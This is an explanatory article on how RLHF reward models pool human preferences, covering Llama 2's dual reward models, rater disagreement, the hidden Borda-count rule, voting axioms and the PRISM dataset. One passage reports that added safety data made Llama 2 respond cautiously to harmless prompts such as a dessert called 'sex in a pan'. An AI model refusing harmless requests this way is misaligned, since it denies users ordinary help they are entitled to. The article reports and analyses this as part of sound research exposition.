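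Meta gave raters separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each. Meta also trained the helpfulness model on safety comparisons. A tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, which made that model better at choosing between two safe responses.

On safety comparisons, the safety model matched the raters 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model matched them 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Neither model was meant to serve both purposes, so the figures don't measure how much Meta gained by using two models instead of one.

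Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so Meta combined the two scores, each first converted to a value between 0 and 1, with a rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a detailed response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a cautious one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If Meta has tagged the prompt as one that might elicit unsafe responses, only safety counts, so the cautious response wins, 0.95 to 0.2. If the prompt has no tag, only helpfulness counts because both safety scores are above the cutoff, so the detailed response wins, 0.9 to 0.6. If the detailed response's safety score were 0.14 instead, it would be below the cutoff, so the response's reward would be 0.14 rather than 0.9 and it would lose.

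In a pooled dataset, the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the raters' choices and on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collects. Under Meta's rule, raters influence both scores, but Meta decides which score applies by tagging prompts and setting the cutoff. Meta also excluded every comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people prefer safer responses.

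With separate scores, a developer can change a cutoff in an afternoon, while changing the balance within a pooled score takes new training and perhaps new data. The rule for combining the scores can also be inspected. But separate scores don't settle disagreements about safety itself. If half the raters consider a response dangerous and half consider it fine, the safety model averages their judgments, as a pooled model would.

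A fixed cutoff requires a scale with a fixed zero, which comparisons can't provide. Meta's raters had also marked which responses were safe, and the safety model learned to predict these marks as well as the choices. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert admired the use of two reward models but thought the method of combining them needed work for cases where one score was high and the other low. As Meta added safety data, the policy responded more cautiously to harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

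### Whether the size of a gap matters

Margins are useful only if the size of a score gap affects the policy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. Stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order doesn't change which response is best. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how often each response wins, and the longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describes this as potentially a harder problem.

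The argument is correct when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because the developer keeps the same response whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10. Meta trained the early versions of Llama 2 this way, by having the model imitate its own best responses.

Later versions also went through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the score differences matters as well as the order. If the starting model produces three responses equally often, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, and the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy gives the top response 67% of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, it gives that response almost always. Meta noticed a related problem with its margins, which pushed scores towards two extremes. It warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work on calibration.

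If order is all that matters, a simpler method will do. Sun and colleagues separate each pair and train an ordinary classifier to predict, for one response at a time, whether it won or lost:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}}) - \log \sigma(-s_{\text{loser}})$$

The score $s$ then measures how likely a response is to beat a randomly drawn opponent. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores have a fixed zero point, which corresponds to even odds of winning.

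Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and prompts from HH-RLHF. They used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew as more labels were wrong, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. Human raters disagree far more often than that, which seems to favour the classifiers.

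But the labels on these pairs came from an existing reward model, not from people. The researchers treated its scores as true and added errors, more of them where two scores were close. Each pair therefore had one correct order, and every wrong label was a mistake about that order. The experiment gives little evidence about raters who want different things, or about reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not run because it would have cost too much.

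They also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons are easy to simulate, but a person may not know whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax. Reward scores can be somewhat comparable across prompts even without such comparisons. Llama 2's responses with higher reward scores tended to get higher marks when three raters marked them on a seven-point scale.

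### Large gaps for divided pairs

A reward model that perfectly fitted many labels for each pair would have small gaps between its scores for the two responses where raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in practice in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose public versions had included only combined judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs.

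After setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes for the disagreement, often several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to call either preference wrong.

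The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choice, as developers often do when a comparison has several labels. The table shows the average probability the MultiPref model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Pairs in MultiPref | Average predicted win rate of the favourite |
| --- | --- |
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% |
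| Most raters called a tie | 66% |

The reward model scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Majority labels are part of the cause, because they record a three-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. But training on every rater's label didn't solve the problem. If a small score gap were a sign of disagreement, a randomly chosen pair that divided raters would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. With all labels included, this was true only 44% of the time in MultiPref and 49% in HelpSteer2, no better than the 50% expected by chance.

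One likely reason is that the network must predict the score gap for a new pair from the text alone. Responses that divide people often differ conspicuously, as when one refuses and the other complies. If the network has learned a general preference for one of these features, the gap will be wide. Raters call a tie when the responses are similar, and the gaps do shrink in those cases. So the size of a gap may depend more on how much two responses differ than on how many people would choose each.

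Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks that predict a mean and a spread for each response, but their loss uses ties and strengths of preference and allows the two responses' scores to vary together. This network was better at detecting disagreement, but still weak. It ranked a pair that raters disagreed on as more contentious than a pair they agreed on 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2. It predicted raters' choices as accurately as Bradley–Terry did.

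### Margins from estimated disagreement

Another approach keeps the single score and adjusts the margin. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, wanted large margins for choices that nearly everyone would make and small ones for contested choices. Collecting several human labels for every pair would have cost too much, so they asked the language model Llama 3 for ten judgments and calculated

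$$m = \frac{\left|\,k - 5\,\right|}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of judgments in favour of one of the responses. A ten-to-nothing vote gives a margin of 1, seven to three gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. An even split leaves the ordinary loss in place, so the method doesn't pull contested scores together. It widens the other gaps.

To test the result, three people estimated, for each of 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.66, was on pairs from PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries, but that figure is based on 25 pairs.

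The formula ignores which side the AI judgments favour, so even if all ten contradict the human label, the margin is still 1 and training pushes hardest towards the human's choice. The ten judgments also vary because a single language model samples its words at random, and this variation need not resemble the variation among people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's own confidence instead of outside judgments, which seems risky if reward models are confident about pairs that people disagree on.

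### Marks for each response

HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, returns to marking single responses. It has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, and raters marked every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To limit differences between raters, the guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024) describe each mark in words. For helpfulness, a 4 means the response is completely in the spirit of the request, and a 2 means it helps in part but misses the overall goal.

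A reward model can learn to predict these marks directly by minimising the squared error. Its scores then have a defined zero and unit, and it keeps separate the qualities that a comparison merges. As with Meta's rule, the raters describe the responses and the developer sets the weights. Suppose response A gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, and response B gets 3 and 1. A wins if only helpfulness counts, but B wins, 2 to 1, if the developer subtracts the verbosity mark. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead treats each combination of attributes in the same data as a separate target and tests whether a model can adapt to it.

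Giving each response its own mark doesn't by itself preserve disagreement between raters, because training with squared error pulls the model toward the average mark. Marks of 0 and 4 have the same effect as two marks of 2. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model trained on combined helpfulness marks put the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite responses. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the samples with high disagreement. NVIDIA's next release of this kind, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), went back to comparisons graded by strength. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons, some of them on tasks in science, programming and languages other than English.

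*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines marks with comparisons. A language model reads a prompt and a response, and the method takes the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word. These form a distribution over marks. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the chance that a mark drawn from its distribution is higher:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_a(s) \sum_{t<s} p_b(t)$$

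For example, suppose response $a$ has a 60% chance of a mark of 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, while $b$ has equal chances of a 6 and a 3. An 8 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so $a$ wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Each response's final score is its average mark.

Comparisons alone can't establish that a score of 7 means "good", so the method can also use responses labelled good, normal or bad. It pushes scores towards 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. The paper compared this method with Bradley–Terry models trained on the same data, using a test of role-playing conversations.

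| Reward model | Correct order in pairs | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 75.3% | 67.9 |
| Distribution over marks | 74.4% | 68.1 |
| Distribution over marks, with quality labels | 75.8% | 70.2 |

The overall result also includes how often the top-scoring response was actually good and the bottom-scoring one bad. Adding a margin to the old method achieved most of the new method's benefit. The quality labels improved results further, especially in judging whether the best available response was good.

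The paper also argues that a distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement among raters. The formula allows this, but higher accuracy and better calibration don't show that such peaks correspond to groups of people. A network could also produce two peaks because it can't determine whether an answer is correct.

### Human comparisons beside AI labels and checked answers

Much of the data behind these newer reward models doesn't come directly from people. The ordinal model's general training set includes UltraFeedback, in which an AI system graded the responses. AI also drafted the model's general quality labels, which people then corrected. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, people verified a limited set of preferences, which language models then used as guidance to curate millions more.

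AI labels save money but can hide disagreement among human raters. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare pairs of MultiPref responses, with the option of a tie. The judge named a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When raters had split over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time. A dataset labelled by this judge would therefore show a fairly consistent preference for complying with requests that had divided the raters.

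Developers can often do without preferences for mathematics and programming, because a program can check the result. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, from the operators of Chatbot Arena, test reward models in two parts. One part contains 16,038 human choices between chatbots' responses. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which software can mark as right or wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives results for both parts.

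| Judge or reward model | Human choices | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, a general language model | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 64.6% | 67.3% |

The model that was best at recognising correct answers was the worst of these three at predicting what people chose. Evidently, improvement at one task is not proof of improvement at the other.

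*RewardBench 2* (2025), another test of reward models, includes questions with many equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with smaller gaps among the correct answers than between the correct and wrong ones. Accuracy on pairs with a single winner doesn't measure whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers, such as red and blue.

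Reports on finished language models describe using different sources of reward for different tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) on mathematics and code with rewards from automatic checks. For general requests, it used reward models based on preferences. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) lists three sources of reward: fixed rules, an AI judge given a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences for cases with no reference answer. Human comparisons therefore provide less of the training signal than they did for InstructGPT, but they are still used for open-ended requests, where raters can most easily disagree.

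## The student-aid example and the voting rule inside a pooled score

A pooled score comes from one reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons. If raters want different things, the fitting has to combine their choices. Developers rarely decide how, because the loss function already contains a rule for this. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the rule. They begin with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college.

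The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers include information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The wealthier students benefit slightly, but low-income students may never find out how they could afford college.

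The paper suggests that 80% of the customers might be wealthy but doesn't specify how much each answer is worth to anyone, so the values in this table are illustrative.

| Answer | Worth to better-off students (80%) | Worth to low-income students (20%) | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant information | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Other content | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

Average utility is how much an answer is worth to people on average, counting how strongly each person cares. The grant information has the higher average utility. But each student picks the answer that is worth more to them, so the other content wins 80% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this win rate gives the grant information a pooled score that is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ lower.

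A better-off student gains 0.1 by picking the other content, and a low-income student gains 0.9 by picking the grants, but each choice adds one record to the data. If the grant information were worth 100 to every low-income student, the gap would still be 1.39. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the best policy would mention the grants in one answer out of five with the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 1, and in about one out of a million with $\beta$ at 0.1.

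Nobody in this example made a mistake, and more comparisons from the same customers would only confirm the result. The result occurs because family income is hidden context. If students mentioned it in their prompts, the reward model could learn to score the grant information high for some of them and low for others.

### Why the score counts wins

The rule inside the loss is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. It ranks options by their average rate of winning against the other options. For $N$ possible responses to a prompt,

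$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

where a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that response $a$ gets a higher pooled score than response $b$ exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The reason is that training comes to rest when the forces from each response's wins and losses cancel. At that point

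$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ if it is compared once with every response, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation back to Zermelo's work on chess tournaments. The equation also explains why pooling the judgments of Bradley's two pork tasters ranked the diets by total wins.

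The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often, that there are enough comparisons to determine every win rate, and that each response can take any score independently of the others. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. They are trained on a few comparisons per prompt, and one set of weights produces all the scores. The theorem therefore describes the values that the loss pushes the scores toward, and a trained network's scores may differ from them.

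The Borda count of $a$ is also the average, over raters, of the share of all responses that each rater likes less than $a$. This helps explain what went wrong for the low-income students, because it shows that a rater's values affect the count only through how they rank the responses. With two responses, a rater can only rank one above the other, so a preference of 0.9 counts no more than one of 0.1.

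With more responses, positions can carry some information about strength of preference. Suppose the company adds four answers to the comparisons. Low-income students, who are 20% of the total, rank all four between the grant information and the other content, which puts the grant information five positions ahead. The other 80% still rank the grant information directly below the other content, so for them it is one position behind. Since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1, the grant information gets the higher score. But this depends on four answers that happened to fall in between, and a different four might have changed nothing.

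The Borda count gives less weight to extreme values than average utility does, which hurts the low-income students here. But Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that average utility is always the better guide. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

### When comparisons reveal average utility

The two orders agree in some populations. The paper proves this for raters who value each response at its average utility plus a random deviation. The deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that distribution must allow small differences between deviations, as a bell curve does. A response with a higher average utility is then more likely to beat any given rival, so it has a higher Borda count. The condition fits raters who want the same thing but judge it imprecisely, like Thurstone's observer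 of handwriting.

It doesn't fit the students' values, which have a standard deviation of 0.24 for the grant information and 0.16 for the other content. The deviations also aren't independent, because the students who value the grant information more than average value the other content less.

A better way of fitting the scores could not solve this in general. Suppose the grant information were worth only 0.4 to low-income students. They would still prefer it to the other content, which is worth 0.1 to them, so the comparisons would again split 80 to 20. But the grant information's average utility would be 0.40, below the other content's 0.42. The correct ranking would be reversed while the data stayed the same, so any method that uses only comparisons must get one of the two cases wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with an even split. An option worth 3 to half the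 raters and −1 to the rest has an average utility of 1, and an option worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest has an average of −1. Both win half the time against an option worth 0 to everyone.

Even if people who care little choose less consistently, win rates don't reliably reveal strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in value, which it doesn't under the logistic curve.

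If raters instead said how much each response was worth to them, ordinary regression on their answers would recover the average utility, provided all raters used the same unit. Another option is to collect at least two comparisons from each rater and record which ones came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues survey work showing that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, this is enough to identify the types of rater in the population and their proportions. This method can't be used on a dataset without rater IDs, such as HH-RLHF.

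### Five raters and three responses

The Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two responses, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. Suppose five raters rank responses A, B and C.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

A beats B by three to two and C by three to two, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. But if all five raters compare all three pairs, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

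| Comparison | Raters' choices | Reward model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the fit matches each response's total wins instead. Out of ten comparisons each, A wins six, B wins seven and C wins two. B leads because every rater prefers it to C. If the developers remove C, which no rater puts first, only the three-to-two vote for A over B remains, and A leads by 0.41 instead.

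B is arguably a reasonable winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability, and cite the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. If the three majority raters barely prefer A and the other two strongly dislike it, B also has the higher average utility.

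The majority's choice can also have the highest average utility. In a similar example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value the first response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second response, 90% of raters give it a value of 3 and the rest a value of 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and on every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. The Borda count still ranks the second response first. A pooled score can therefore go against both the majority and average utility, and nothing in the comparisons shows when this happens.

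### Near-copies and the choice of pairs

The scores of 1.24 and 1.55 also depend on how often raters see each pair, even if none of the five raters' preferences change. If the developers collect twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each of the other two pairs, A and B tie. With three times as many, A leads by 0.12.

Every rater in the example places C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Adding C gives B five more wins but A only three. Social choice theorists, who study group decisions mathematically, call such near-identical options clones. A good voting rule shouldn't let clones change which of the other options wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) says the Borda count "badly violates" this requirement. Clones are rare in elections for office, but a language model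 asked for several responses often produces the same answer in different words.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Near-copies share a region, so each counts for less. If A gets half the weight in the five-rater example, and B and C a quarter each, B's lead shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.11. Some of the lead remains because the remedy's guarantee assumes that small differences in wording change win rates only slightly, and here all five raters notice the difference between B and C. The remedy also requires someone to choose how to measure closeness between responses.

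### Reasons to misreport

If the three raters who like A best knew how the scores work, they could help A by lying about a pair that doesn't include it. If one of them falsely said that C is better than B, B would drop to six wins and tie with A. If two of them did, A would come first.

People can manipulate ratings in a similar way. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response out of ten. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. Honest ratings would average 5, but this person can lower the average to 4 by reporting a 0. If the developers used the median instead, the result would be 6 either way. The median prevents this manipulation when the result is a single number and everyone wants it close to their own rating. For choices among three or more options, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every reasonable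 voting rule, people can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the problem to policies. They assume that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that raters want to influence what the final policy does. For one existing method of combining raters' feedback, they show that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

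With $k$ raters, any method that entirely removes the incentive to lie can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility, or a fortieth with 40 raters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature and judges policies by cautious estimates. Under further assumptions, a rater gains little by lying, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. The method requires a record of which rater made each comparison.

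These arguments are about incentives, and none of these papers reports raters actually lying to steer a model. A contractor who can lose the job for disagreeing with the researchers has more reason to guess the expected answer than to promote a preferred one. Contractors also seldom know how other people voted. Conitzer and colleagues note that not knowing can weaken the incentive to lie, though developers often can't guarantee that raters lack this information. The danger is greater when the raters are the users, as in the student-aid example, or when a campaign group can take part.

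### Testing the score against axioms

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, which are properties that any acceptable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models should be judged the same way. They write that maximum likelihood makes sense when raters are imprecise observers of one truth, but that people can also disagree because they have different values. The table applies four common axioms to a pooled score that meets the assumptions of the Borda theorem.

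| Axiom | Requirement | Does the pooled score meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto optimality | If every rater prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Yes |
| Majority consistency | A response that more than half the raters rank first comes first | No |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner comes first | No |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking | No |

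All three failures occur in the five-rater example. Three of the five raters rank A first, A is the Condorcet winner, and the majority's choices form the ranking A, B, C, but the reward model's ranking is B, A, C.

Ge and colleagues prove something more surprising about linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. This is how a reward model works if developers train only its last layer. With the Bradley–Terry loss or any similar convex loss, such a model can fail even Pareto optimality, so that every rater prefers one response and the model scores the other higher. (The published proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected, according to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.)

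*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a single rater and a cap on the size of the weights. The following numbers fit that example. The rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The last column shows the scores from the best fit when the squares of the two weights must add up to 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Worth to the rater | Fitted score |
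| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the fitted model ranks b higher. Response a differs greatly from the other two on the first feature, so putting nearly all the available weight on that feature reduces the loss most. Responses b and c are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. With one rater, the limit on total weight has to be imposed from outside the data. With several raters, disagreement also limits the weight, because a large score gap on a disputed pair produces a heavy loss for every rater who prefers the lower-scored response.

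Developers usually train the whole network, not only the last layer, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy extend it to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small networks with one hidden layer. They also find that evenly spread comparisons restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards under suitable assumptions, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail. These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often. Unanimity is also rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity.

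Ge and colleagues offer an alternative that meets all four axioms wherever a linear reward can. It uses the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats by majority. The method considers the responses that some linear reward can rank first and gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills each later place in the same way, never reversing a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing RLHF.

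Nasipuri and colleagues compared their linear reward with a linear Bradley–Terry model on a dataset that records each annotator's labels. Their reward violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often in total. Some improvement was expected because their method penalises these violations, and the figure doesn't measure whether people would like the resulting policy better.

### The case for choosing the rule openly

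If every reward model contains a voting rule, developers could choose it on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues argue that they should, and show why the choice matters with an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second | C, B, A |
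| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Keeps the clearest majorities and drops the narrowest one that conflicts with them | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules, so the votes alone don't determine the outcome. A developer who uses the standard loss has chosen the rule in the first row, perhaps without knowing it.

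In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a group ranking can't meet a few modest conditions at once unless one person dictates the result. One of these conditions is that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. The complaint that removing C reverses A and B therefore applies, for some set of voters, to every rule that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, though rules differ in which sets of voters cause the reversal.

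Conitzer and colleagues suggest two places for an explicit rule. Several people could rank the same responses, and the developer would combine their rankings with a voting rule it chooses before training the reward model. Alternatively, the reward model could also take a description of the rater and predict that person's rating. The developer would then predict ratings for a sample that represents the people affected, and combine the predictions.

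In the student-aid example, this second design could predict that low-income students rate the grant information at 1.0 and better-off students at 0.4, with a weighted average of 0.52. A developer could give the low-income students extra weight, and anyone could see and dispute that decision. But the design needs ratings on a shared scale, personal information about raters, and accurate predictions for small groups. It also doesn't settle who gets to choose the rule, even though the rule is explicit.

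### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it breaks nearly all the majority axioms. They answer that the axioms fail when the data contain split votes, but real data usually don't. With only one rater per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. They prove that with exactly one label for every pair, the standard loss satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, so a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score.

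For developers who collect several labels per pair, they recommend keeping only the majority's choice. Minimizing the loss then ranks responses by their Copeland scores and, if every rater has a complete ranking, meets all four axioms. In the five-rater example, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so A comes first. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that this proof, too, assumes each response can have any score. With a linear reward, training on majority labels can again violate Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues had shown.

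The guarantee for single labels refers to the majority in the recorded data. With one label per pair, that majority is one person. Suppose the developers pick one of the five raters at random for each pair. The labels for A against B and A against C each come from the minority 40% of the time, while B always beats C.

| Recorded labels | Probability | First place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B and C | 36% | A |
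| B beats A and C | 40% | B |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

The loss returns the recorded winner in the first two rows, but that winner is A, the majority's choice, only 36% of the time, and B comes first more often. If one rater judges all three pairs, as when a contractor ranked all the responses for InstructGPT, A comes first 60% of the time, which is the chance that the rater belongs to the majority.

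With more labels per pair, the recorded majority matches the real one more often, but the improvement is slow. In a large population with the same two rankings in the same proportions, A would be the recorded winner 42% of the time with three raters per pair. Reaching 90% would take roughly 65 raters per pair.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose a thousand similar prompts each have a response like A, one like B and one like C, with one label for every pair. Within each prompt, all win rates are 0 or 1. Across the thousand prompts, responses like A beat those like B about 600 times and those like C about 600 times, and responses like B beat those like C every time. A network that can tell the three kinds of response apart, but not the prompts, fits these totals best with the same scores as before, 1.24, 1.55 and 0. Its shared weights pool the labels into split votes,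 so the scores again follow the Borda count. The theorem does not cover this case because it treats each prompt separately.

Xiao and colleagues concede that the consistency they found in current practice is "largely incidental", a side effect of saving on labels. They chose their majority vote deliberately, and it works as intended when each pair has enough raters. But it discards the size of the majority, and because the favourite then never loses, its lead in score can grow without limit.

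This would make matters worse for the students. The majority label records only that the other content beats the grant information, and leaves out the 20% who chose differently. Under the ordinary loss and a $\beta$ of 1, the policy would still mention the grants one time in five, but with majority labels it would eventually stop mentioning them. In the second half of their paper, Xiao and colleagues themselves call it unfair to ignore a minority of two voters in five, and propose that a policy should produce two responses in proportion to how many people prefer each.

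## PRISM, ratings from 75 countries and the stability of raters' answers

Several remedies for the pooled score need a record of who made each choice, which HH-RLHF lacks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides one by linking each rating of a chatbot response to a profile of the person who gave it. The ratings come from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Stiennon and colleagues had trained raters to share the researchers' standard, but the PRISM team gave raters no rules about what makes a response good and steered them towards subjects on which people disagree.

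### A survey, then six conversations

PRISM recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. It sampled 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, it ran 33 national studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific users would not dominate the sample. Participants had to speak English, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

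Each participant first filled in a survey on their background and use of chatbots. They described their values in a few sentences, wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave, and rated the importance of various qualities out of 100. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful responses, and these qualities averaged between 86 and 89. The importance of a model fitting their values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale.

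Participants then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two responses at each later turn. The researchers told all the models to stay under 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 ratings.

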